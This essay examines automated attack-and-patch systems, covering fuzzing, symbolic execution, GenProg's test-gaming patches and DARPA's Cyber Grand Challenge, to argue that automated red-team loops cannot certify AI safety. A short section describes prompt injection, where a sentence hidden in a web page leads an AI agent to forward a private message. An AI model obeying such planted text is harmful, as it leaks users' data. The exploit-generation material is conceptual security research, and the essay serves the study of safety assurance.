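# Limits of autonomous attack-and-patch systems as a model for AI safety assurance

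## How attack-and-patch systems work and what safety assurance requires

An attack-and-patch system is software that searches other software for security flaws, shows that each flaw is real by triggering it, and writes a repair, all without human intervention. Researchers call it a cyber reasoning system (CRS). DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two competitions for such systems: the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, which moved the contest to real open-source code.

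A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what it should not. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine or secret data. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

Developers of AI models now run a similar loop on their own products. In an automated red-team loop, one AI system attacks another, and the developer uses the successful attacks to improve the target. After some rounds, the attacks may stop working. Whether that is enough to certify the target as safe depends on why the loop works for software and on what safety engineers mean by assurance, which requires much more than a clean test result.

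### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A library's catalog program might store a reading list of ten books. A visitor types a position, and the program prints the title stored there. If the programmer forgot to check that the position is between 1 and 10, a visitor who types 11 gets whatever is next in the computer's memory. In this example that is gibberish, but in a program that handles sensitive data it could be someone's password.

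C and C++ programs are prone to this mistake because the languages leave the check to the programmer. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018), a survey of tools that catch such errors, classes it as a spatial safety violation, meaning that the program accesses memory outside the object it should have used.

A CRS first finds the flaw by running or analyzing the program until some input makes it misbehave. It then proves the flaw by saving that input, here the number 11, and running the program on it again. The saved input is called a proof of vulnerability (PoV). *SoK*, an analysis of the AI Cyber Challenge by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes a PoV as an input that triggers abnormal execution, such as a crash. A PoV doesn't have to give an attacker any advantage, so it is easier for a CRS to produce than an exploit.

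Next the system writes a patch, a change that should remove the flaw and keep the program's functions. For the reading list, one line that refuses any position below 1 or above 10 is enough. The system then tests the patch. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven finalist systems rebuilt the patched program and ran the PoV against it again, and that six of the seven also ran the project's own functional tests, which check that ordinary use still works. If the patch fails, the system tries again. If it passes, it is ready to deploy. In the competition, deploying a patch meant submitting it to the organizers. For software in use, the maintainers have to accept the change and ship it.

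### How a machine finds the flaw

The simplest way to find bugs is fuzzing, which means trying a great many inputs and seeing what breaks. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) defines it roughly as running a program on inputs from outside the range it expects. The word comes from a 1990 program that produced streams of random characters. A fuzzer aimed at the reading list might try 3, then −7, then 99999, then "cat". Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach somewhere new, and make small changes to those. *Orion* (2025) explains that this lets the fuzzer gradually pick up the structure of valid inputs without starting from scratch each time. Fuzzing is now routine, and Google's continuous fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, covers more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026).

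Suppose, though, that the library program shows its list only after the visitor enters a particular eight-digit staff code. Each random guess has a one in a hundred million chance of being right. Symbolic execution handles such checks better. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the analysis replaces each concrete input with a symbol, say *c* for the code and *p* for the position, and records the conditions that each path through the program imposes. At every branch it splits into two copies, one of which adds the branch condition to its record while the other adds the opposite. The copy that reaches the line where the program reads the list has recorded "*c* equals the staff code". A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, takes that record together with the extra condition *p* > 10 and returns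 the right code and the number 11.

Symbolic execution would find every unsafe input if it could explore every path. But thirty independent yes-or-no branches create more than a billion paths, and loops add more. Baldoni and colleagues thought exhaustive exploration was unlikely to scale beyond small applications, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still identifies constraint solving as the main bottleneck. Practical tools instead run the program on a real input, follow the path it takes, then reverse one branch condition and solve for an input that takes the other branch. This misses some paths but has been useful. Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic tools at Microsoft accounted for nearly 30% of the bugs found by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7.

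Both techniques have to notice the misbehavior when it happens, which can be difficult. In the reading list example, asking for position 11 may not crash the program, which prints some gibberish and carries on. Sanitizers catch much of this misbehavior by having the compiler insert extra checks that stop the program at the moment of a bad access. AddressSanitizer, which is widely used, puts forbidden strips of memory ("red zones") around every object and consults a map of valid memory before each access. *MallocSan* (2026) reports that it slows programs by 73% on average and uses about 3.4 times the memory, which is acceptable in testing. Position 11 lands in the red zone, so the program halts with a report, but position 5,000 may fall beyond the red zone in another valid object and produce no report, a limitation that *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) acknowledges.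 Other sanitizers record which object each pointer belongs to and can catch position 5,000 too, but Song and colleagues describe them as more prone to false alarms and generally incompatible with code that lacks the same checks. Any sanitizer's result holds only for the single run it checked.

### The oracle

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a test succeeded. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a procedure that tells correct behavior from incorrect, and trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. A machine can run the attack-and-patch cycle on its own only if it has an automatic oracle. Otherwise, a person has to check every result, so the speed of the other steps helps little.

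Memory errors are easy to recognize automatically when they occur, because a program that crashes or reads outside its own objects is wrong whatever its purpose. The detector needs no information about what the program does with library books. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. Checking whether position 4 prints the right title requires a specification, and where nobody has written one, the last resort is a human who knows what the program is for.

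Their survey also defines soundness and completeness for oracles. D(a) means that the oracle accepts a test run *a*, and G(a) means that the run is correct. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is correct. In general, an oracle cannot be both. AddressSanitizer is close to complete, because an alarm nearly always means that something is wrong. It is not sound, because position 5,000 can pass without an alarm.

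Repair depends on automatic checks much more than attack does. A system can prove a flaw exists with a single alarm, and alarms are reliable. To validate a patch, the absence of an alarm has to be good evidence that the flaw is gone, and the tests have to cover everything the patch might have disturbed. Suppose a program holds ten books, and requesting number 11 or higher triggers a flaw. A patch that refuses only the number 11 would pass the re-test but leave the flaw reachable through 12. A patch that refuses everything above 9 would remove the flaw but also block access to the tenth book, and the functional tests would catch this only if one of them requested that book. A patch is called semantically incorrect if it passes the automatic checks but fails to fix the flaw or damages the program.

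Even the easier half can go wrong for mundane reasons. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw from the AI Cyber Challenge that crashed the program only on the second execution. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once detected no crash and discarded a valid proof of the flaw.

### What safety assurance asks for

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. To be definite enough to be true or false, the claim must state a property, limits on its value, the conditions under which the limits hold, and for how long. For example, "On the library's public terminals, for one year after release, fewer than one request in ten million will reveal memory outside the reading list" is definite enough, while "The catalog program is secure" is too vague.

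Such a claim is usually made through a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for the most capable AI systems and divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that state what "safe enough" means, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case does not apply. One of its examples limits acceptable risk to a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more.

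Two features of the method matter for automated testing. It assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues otherwise, and its conclusion must be about an outcome. "The system was tested with state-of-the-art techniques" describes a process, so Buhl and colleagues accept it as evidence but not as the conclusion. The Ministry of Defence asks for evidence that no test of the finished product could supply, including proof that the safety requirements were right and that the people in key roles were competent.

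Researchers disagree about how much a safety case can rest on testing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the older tradition of safety engineering, in which safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They object that recent safety cases for AI mostly argue that a system is safe because its developer could not find problems with it at deployment. Aircraft engines, they write, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step among many. This seems right about aviation, but it is less clear whether AI developers have comparable engineering knowledge to draw on. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. They also report that critics say safety cases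 in general give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work in any industry.

### Finding faults, reducing them, certifying that few remain

An attack-and-patch system can deliver three different results, and it is easy to mistake one for the next. It can find a fault, which a single PoV is enough to prove. It can reduce the number of faults, provided that the patch works and adds no new ones. Certifying that few faults remain is the third result, and it requires a claim about all the inputs that nobody tried.

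Testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued around 1970 in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His example is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore samples a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. The problem grows with program size. If a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with probability of about *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, so a program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has only about a 37% chance of being correct.

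Dijkstra concluded that certification is hopeless as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, and that one has to use its internal structure. This works for the reading list. Only one line of code reads the list, a check now guards that line, and symbolic execution can confirm that the check rejects every position outside 1 to 10. The result is a real certificate, but it covers only one property of one very small program.

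The number of flaws found is a poor measure of a program's safety because it also depends on the quality of the search. Finding fifty flaws in a month may reflect a good search rather than a bad program, and finding none may reflect a weak search. A long run of failed attacks does put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, but only for attacks drawn in the same way as those already tried.

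### The analogy with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to read mail, browse the web, or run code. A successful attack might be a sentence hidden in a web page that leads the agent to forward a private message. The grader that decides whether an attack succeeded is often another AI model, which reads a record of the session. The developer can repair the agent by retraining the model or adding a filter that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. Capability tests then check whether the agent can still do its ordinary work.

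| In software | In a red-team loop for an AI agent | How close the pair looks at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Program | AI agent | Loose: people can read a program's source code, while an agent's behavior comes out of training and can vary from run to run |
| Proof of vulnerability | Successful attack | Fairly close: each is a saved input that produced bad behavior |
| Crash detector | Grader | Weak |
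| Patch | Retraining or filter | Weak |
| Functional tests | Capability tests | Fairly close: each samples ordinary use and can miss damage elsewhere |

The grader looks weak because forwarding a message, unlike reading past the end of a list, is not wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong depends on whose message it was and what the user wanted. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that many desired properties of learned systems are difficult to specify formally. A grader that returns a score between 0 and 1 is what Barr and colleagues call a probabilistic oracle, and their definitions require it to be right more often than a coin flip by a real margin before repeated grading can increase confidence. The patch looks weak because retraining adjusts a very large number of parameters at once and no line in the result corresponds to the flaw, whereas the repair to the reading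 list changes one line whose effect anyone can trace.

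## 2008–2015: the first programs that wrote exploits and patches

The one-line repair to the reading list protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who compares the old program with the new one will see an added check that refuses positions above 10, and can guess that the old program mishandles position 11. Attackers had worked backwards from patches by hand for years. In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues) showed that software could do much of this work.

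### Exploits from patches

The system needs only the compiled versions of the old program, P, and the patched one, P′. It searches for an input *x* for which φ(P(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(P′(*x*)) = safe, where φ is the rule that labels a run safe or unsafe. An off-the-shelf tool first compares the two programs and lists the checks that the patch added. For each new check, the system builds a formula for the conditions under which an input reaches the check and fails it, and a constraint solver looks for such an input. The system then runs the old program on that input under a monitor that detects unsafe behavior.

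The researchers tried this on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each. Microsoft had already patched all the flaws, but the researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five. The fastest result took under 30 seconds, including the comparison of the two versions, and the slowest took a little over six minutes. By contrast, it took about a day for 80% of machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues concluded that anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit". One remedy they discussed was to send out encrypted patches and then release the key to everyone at once.

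In April 2008, Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* called the paper overstated, arguing that its "exploits" were not working exploits and that the method automated only one of the many steps an attacker needs. The complaint about the definition is fair, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke the safety rule, which is closer to a proof of vulnerability than to an exploit as defined earlier. For three of the flaws, the first result was only a crash, and taking control meant repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit assumed. But another generated input read protected files on a web server, which is a working attack.

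The method handles only flaws that a patch fixes by adding a check. If the programmer had enlarged the reading list's memory instead, there would be no new check to fail. Large formulas were also a problem. For a flaw in Windows networking code, the solver finished in about 20 seconds when the formula covered 496 paths through the program, but it ran out of memory at 10,416 paths.

### Exploits from the program alone

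Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, removed the need for a patch. Their system, whose name stands for automatic exploit generation, starts from a program's source code and finds the flaw itself. They define an exploit as an input ε that satisfies

Π<sub>bug</sub>(ε) ∧ Π<sub>exploit</sub>(ε) = true

The first condition holds if the input makes the program break a safety rule, for example by writing outside an object's memory. The second holds if the same input also hands control to the attacker's code. AEG uses symbolic execution on the source code to find inputs that meet the first condition. It then runs the compiled program to find out how its memory is laid out, adds the second condition to the formula, and uses a solver to find an input that meets both. Finally, it runs the program on that input and checks whether a shell opens, a prompt where the attacker can run commands.

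A program has too many possible paths to explore them all, so AEG explores only those that look promising. For instance, it can consider only inputs long enough to overflow the program's largest buffer. Without such limits, KLEE, the symbolic execution tool on which the group built AEG, found only one of the flaws that AEG exploited.

AEG produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs, and two of them used zero-days. It took just under two minutes per exploit on average. Nine of the 16 took less than 20 seconds, and the slowest took 21 minutes. The group picked the programs from public advisories, so someone had already found a flaw in each, and the results therefore don't give a success rate. Ten exploits needed no help from the user, but for the other six the user had to supply part of the input's format, such as the "@" in an email address.

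AEG handled two kinds of flaw: overflows on the stack (the memory that holds a function's local data) and misuse of text-formatting functions. It did not try to get past address randomization, which moves a program's memory around between runs, or non-executable memory, which stops the processor from running data as code, though both defenses were already common. Both zero-days required control of the program's environment variables, settings that normally only a local user can change, and Avgerinos and colleagues admit that most such attacks are "not terribly exciting".

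Largely the same group then removed the need for source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that works directly on compiled programs. The main obstacle was memory, because copying the program's state at every branch eventually uses it all up. Restarting the program for each path avoids this but wastes time. Mayhem copies the state until it reaches a memory limit, then saves unfinished paths to disk and returns to them later.

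Mayhem demonstrated 29 exploitable flaws in 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, and two of the flaws were zero-days. The exploits took from about two seconds to nearly four hours to produce. For ten of the programs, including six of the seven on Windows, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the program, so it only had to turn the crash into an exploit. That is useful but considerably easier than finding the flaw. When the researchers shortened the crashing inputs for six programs, removing a single character was sometimes enough to make Mayhem miss the flaw within the time limit.

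Mayhem exploited the same kinds of flaw as AEG, and its developers expected address randomization and non-executable memory to stop most of its exploits. They noted that their earlier tool, Q, could often adapt a blocked exploit to get past both defenses, but they did not combine the two systems. Mayhem also could not analyze programs whose threads interact, and it supported only about 30 Linux system calls and 12 Windows library calls, so it could not handle most larger programs.

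Heelan built a similar solver-based method in 2009. He later wrote in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that it works in some settings with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices, but has too many limitations to be a reasonable route to real-world exploit generation. His assessment seems right for the research systems of 2011 and 2012. Mayhem's developers formed a company, ForAllSecure, whose *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes two further years of work to prepare Mayhem for DARPA's competition.

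### Repair by trial and error

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) described the automatic repair system later called GenProg, which makes random changes to a program and keeps the ones that help. It needs the source code, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that already pass and represent what the program should keep doing.

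GenProg records which statements run during the failing test and concentrates its edits on those that the passing tests do not run. It deletes statements there, or inserts or substitutes statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another. It scores each variant by the tests it passes, then keeps the better ones, combines their changes and mutates them again until one passes every test. Finally, it removes changes that made no difference.

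The 2009 paper illustrates this with a short program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, and then runs forever. One possible variant prints the second number and stops. It passes the test that the original program failed, but given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029, when the answer is 21. The researchers knew to include one extra test that rules this variant out, so GenProg finds the proper repair, which is to stop the program right after it prints 55.

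In this first study, GenProg repaired ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. For a larger follow-up, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) collected 105 defects from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the defects, and that each repair took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 in rented computing on average. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming records that the 2009 paper won a gold medal that year at a competition for human-competitive results, and a most-influential-paper award ten years later.

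### The 2015 reanalysis

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic check of whether the patches were correct. It covered GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. A patch counted as plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test in the suite, and as correct if it fixed the defect. Of GenProg's 414 reported patches, 110 were plausible and five were correct. The table counts defects, not patches, because a system can produce several patches for the same defect.

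| System | Defects attempted | Reported repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (deletes code only) | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the drop from 55 to 18 came from faults in the testing. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test setup ran it on the patched copy of the language. A patch could therefore break the script, and the setup could record the result as a pass.

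The count fell from 18 to 2 even though the patches passed the tests properly. Often a single test exercised the faulty feature, and removing the feature made the test pass. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible GenProg patches were equivalent to one deletion or one added statement that exited the function or program early. The patches for one libtiff defect removed a badly written check against integer overflow, which brought back a vulnerability from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

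Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a statement or making a function return early. It did at least as well as the other three systems, with fewer than 1,700 candidate patches to try per defect. They don't recommend Kali for repair, but they think its patches can help a developer see where a bug is.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. The researchers repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced none. The researchers suggest that correct patches were mostly missing from the set of changes GenProg could make, and that its scoring did little to guide the search. Most defects had a single failing test, so a nearly correct variant scored no better than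 the original program.

There are some reasons for caution about these results. GenProg's developers had chosen the benchmark, and Qi and colleagues judged that 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality rather than bugs. Programs with more thorough tests might give better results. But the finding was not limited to C programs. Qi and colleagues cite *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), in which Durieux, Martinez and colleagues examined 42 test-passing patches for Java programs and judged only eight to be clearly correct.

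Repair systems did better when they used more information than a test suite provides. Prophet, which learned from patches written by human programmers, correctly fixed 14 of the 105 defects used to test GenProg. ClearView learned which conditions usually held during a program's normal runs and intervened when an attack violated them. When a red team attacked ten vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, ClearView's patches stopped nine of the attacks. At least four of those nine patches were correct in Qi and colleagues' stricter sense, and the patched browser correctly displayed 57 new harmless pages.

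### Why a patch is harder to prove than an exploit

By 2015, then, the attack systems' results had held up much better than GenProg's. The attack researchers were not simply more careful. They were making a much easier kind of claim, as is clear when the two are written out:

- **Exploit:** there is an input *x* on which P does something unsafe.
- **Patch:** on every input *x*, P′ is free of the flaw, and wherever P already behaved correctly, P′ still does.

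A single run can show whether an exploit works. AEG ran each candidate and checked whether it opened a shell. If it didn't, AEG discarded it and tried again, so errors only wasted time. Tests can't prove that a patch is correct because, as Dijkstra pointed out, they can't show that a program has no bugs. Some of GenProg's test suites were also very thin. The one for Wireshark, a network analyzer, had 63 tests for 2.8 million lines of code. When a wrong patch passes the tests, the system stops searching and reports a success.

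Re-running the saved exploit adds little evidence that a patch works, because a patch can block that exploit without fixing the flaw, as the patch that refused only position 11 did. In one hour, AEG generated 3,265 different exploits for the same flaw in iwconfig, a Linux wireless utility.

The reanalysis had the same imbalance. Qi and colleagues needed only one input that made the patched program fail to show that a patch was wrong, and they produced one for every patch they rejected. To accept the five GenProg patches as correct, they had to read the code and compare its behavior with the developers' fixes. The rejections are therefore better supported than the acceptances, and if anything the true number of correct patches could be lower than five.

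A failed search for an exploit does not prove that none exists. If AEG's solver found no input that met both conditions, the system classified the bug as not exploitable. That is also a claim about every input, and AEG covered only a few kinds of exploit. Even a successful attack needs a check that can confirm it worked. Brumley and colleagues had to confirm two of their five exploits by hand because their monitor detected only misuse of memory. One of the two read protected files, and the other froze the machine.

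A repair system can sometimes guarantee its patches when it has a written specification. Qi and colleagues cite AutoFix-E as an example. It repairs programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers state what each routine requires and guarantees. Most C programs lack such statements, so GenProg relied on tests.

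## 2015–2016: the Cyber Grand Challenge

Researchers who built the early attack and repair systems mostly chose their own test programs. For its Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA instead supplied new programs with deliberate flaws, kept them secret until the contest began, and barred people from helping the machines. It modeled the contest on capture the flag, a game in which each team of hackers defends its own copy of the same software and tries to break into the other teams' copies. The winning team would receive $2 million. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, counts 104 teams at the start in 2014.

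The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Ordinary programs rely on requests to the operating system for tasks such as opening a file, and symbolic execution needs a model of every kind of request. Linux has more than 300 kinds, while DECREE had only seven and no files. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, reports that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible. DECREE's simplicity also limits what the results show about ordinary software. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, a later article by the same team, compare the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. They expected the contest's machines to do as badly on real software as those cars would have done in a city.

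### The qualifier

The qualifying round started on June 3, 2015. Each system received 131 small programs and had 24 hours to crash them and send back patched versions. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that 28 teams took part and found flaws in more than 99 of the programs.

A patch scored nothing unless it stopped at least one attack written by the program's own author, so a system that returned every program unchanged would have scored zero. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring, explain in *House Rules* (2018) that a system could double its points for a program by also crashing the unpatched version.

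Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes how the company's strong entry failed to qualify. The system found flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest total, and successfully patched 94. Its patches ranked fourth for security. But the patched programs ran too slowly, so the system came ninth overall, and only seven teams qualified.

DARPA kept its performance measurement tools secret to prevent teams from tuning their systems to them, so Trail of Bits wrote its own. On those tools, its worst patching method typically added 69% to memory use and 33% to processor time, so the company tuned its patches to use less memory, even though this used more processor time. DARPA's tools measured 28% extra memory and 76% extra processor time, which the company had not expected. By its own measurements, the company would have scored 106 points and placed second, but its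 official score was 21.36. Teams had two chances to try the official tools beforehand, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working in time for either.

### The final

The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. Seven machines competed, each running on 64 servers that DARPA provided. They had to defend 82 new services, usually about 15 at a time. DARPA called each service a challenge set because some consisted of several programs. Nobody could touch the machines once the contest had started. Thompson and Vidas, who both worked on the contest, describe in *CGC Monitor* (2018) a raised stage with no cables leading off it and a robot that carried discs of data across the gap.

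In each round, a machine could submit attacks, patches and filters for its network traffic. A central system ran them all, so the machines never connected to each other directly. The system also let every machine download its rivals' patched programs. DARPA called this consensus evaluation, and one of its purposes was to let rivals find flaws that a patch had introduced.

To prove a vulnerability, a machine now had to do more than crash a program. It had to either make the program crash with agreed values in two processor registers or read four bytes of secret data from the program's memory. Price and colleagues describe the first as a stand-in for running code on someone else's computer and the second as a stand-in for stealing secrets. Both are much closer to a real exploit than an ordinary proof of vulnerability (PoV) is.

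All seven machines used the same fuzzer, AFL, and almost all paired it with symbolic execution. Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found the other 33%. This split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, which often reached a promising part of the code that the fuzzer then explored.

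DARPA also sent the machines thousands of recorded sessions of ordinary use over the network. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* describes how Xandra, which GrammaTech built with the University of Virginia, used them. Replaying a session often failed at once because the service required a different random login code from the one in the recording. Xandra looked for such codes and swapped in the new ones. It then kept only the sessions that reached new parts of the program, so that the slower symbolic analysis was not overloaded with repeats.

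### What a patch cost

In each round, the score for each service was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

| Term | Range | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | Whether the service still worked, and how much extra time, memory and file size it needed |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival's attack succeeded in that round, 1 if any did |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1, plus one-sixth for each of the six rivals that the machine's own attack succeeded against |

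A service could therefore earn from 0 to 400 points in a round. Price and colleagues multiplied the terms so that no team could win by excelling at only one of them. A machine that did nothing still got 200 points for a service, or 100 if a rival broke into that service.

When a machine replaced a program with a patched version, its availability for that service dropped to 0 for one round, and rivals could study the new version. Price and colleagues meant this to imitate the real consequences of taking a service down.

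Suppose a service has 15 rounds left and nobody attacks it. Unpatched, it earns 15 × 200 = 3,000 points. With a flawless patch, it earns 14 × 200 = 2,800. If rivals broke into the unpatched service in every round, it would earn only 1,500 points, so the patch would gain 1,300. Leaving aside points for attacking, a flawless patch gains points overall only if rivals would otherwise have broken in during more than two of the remaining rounds.

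Few patches were flawless, and the scoring penalized extra time or memory beyond the first 5%. Brumley writes that when a patch exceeded that limit, it could be better for Mayhem to leave the buggy original in place, unless there was reason to think that someone was attacking it.

### What the machines achieved

This table lists each machine's final score, along with Team Shellphish's counts of how many services the machine broke into and how many of its own services rivals broke into at least once.

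| System | Team | Final score | Services it broke into | Services it lost at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

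Together, the seven machines broke into only 20 of the 82 services. The services' developers had built 109 vulnerabilities into them, at least one in each service, and had to supply a working attack for each vulnerability. Since every service was flawed, surviving the machines' attacks was almost no evidence that a service was safe.

Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. Some of the misses came from ordinary programming mistakes, including a stray line of code that made it skip part of its work on any service consisting of several programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also see a deeper limit. A human attacker often prepares the program's memory before triggering a bug, but their system could not do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash with memory already in the right state.

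Thompson and Vidas traced the 20 successful attacks to the flaws they used. Six used bugs that the programs' writers did not know about, and four used the intended bug in an unintended way. But whenever several machines broke into the same service, they had found the same bug and exploited it in essentially the same way. Seven machines built around one fuzzer therefore provide much less assurance than seven independent searches would.

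Mayhem won even though it was offline for most of the second half and captured its last flag in round 49. In *The Only Winning Move*, an analysis of DARPA's raw data, the pseudonymous security researcher fuzyll (2016) says that Mayhem was taking too long to receive data. The round-by-round scores in that analysis show that this mattered little. Mayhem finished about 11,500 points ahead of a machine that did nothing all day, and it built essentially all of that lead between rounds 7 and 29. From round 71 to round 94, it scored exactly what a do-nothing machine would have earned. Mayhem had patched only ten programs, and Davidson ranks it sixth of seven for both security and attack but first for availability.

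DARPA (2016) announced Mayhem's victory the next morning. The organizers of the human capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, who had redesigned their contest to match DARPA's format, invited Mayhem to play that weekend. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted that any finish for Mayhem "save last place would be shocking." Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winner (LegitBS, 2016). It was ahead of some human teams at times, on two of the three days according to Brumley.

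Mechanical Phish did better at DEF CON with human help. Its builders were also competing, and it used their interactions with each program as starting points for its own search. The combined team finished tenth. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, more than half of the vulnerabilities the team found came from the machine building on human input, and the machine could not have reached many of these alone.

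### The do-nothing comparison

Team Shellphish's Mechanical Phish broke into more services than any other machine and lost the fewest, but it came third. The team blamed its strategy of patching every service once, as soon as possible, and recalculated its score under three alternative strategies.

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
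| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

Second place was worth $250,000 more than third, and first place was worth $1.25 million more than third. The last row, which attracted the most attention, shows that a team that connected its machine and did nothing else would have beaten five of the seven finalists, including Shellphish.

In its recalculation for the never-patch and do-nothing rows, Team Shellphish found the first round in which any machine broke into any rival's copy of a service, and counted its own copy as broken into from that round onward. This assumption is harsh, since some attacks stopped working or stopped coming. For the patch-after-attacking row, the team used the availability each patch had recorded in the contest. For all three rows, it assumed that the rivals would have behaved exactly as they did.

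That last assumption could overstate how well the do-nothing machine would have done. A rival might have held back an attack because all its opponents had already patched against it, and an unpatched machine would have been vulnerable. Team Shellphish thought this was probably rare, because Mayhem had patched so little. In their analysis, fuzyll raises the same concern and notes that rerunning every submitted attack could settle it.

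That analysis independently calculated a do-nothing score of 258,500 points, which would also have placed third. It used a milder rule, counting a service as lost only in rounds when an attack on it succeeded against at least one competitor. Its totals imply 1,422 service-rounds (one service in play for one round), with successful attacks in only 259 of them.

The exact placings are less reliable than the general pattern. In a service's first round, no machine could yet have patched it, so all seven should have received the same availability score, but their scores differed. Team Shellphish found that the luckiest machine averaged 99.85%, while its own machine, Mechanical Phish, was the unluckiest and averaged 98.24%. Over the whole contest, a gap of that size would be worth about 4,000 points. That is more than the 1,226 points by which doing nothing would have beaten Mechanical Phish, or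 the 1,464 by which patching after attacking would have beaten Mayhem.

Davidson, whose team built Xandra, published a calculation of what each machine gained or lost by defending itself. The calculation separates services that rivals successfully attacked from services that they never did.

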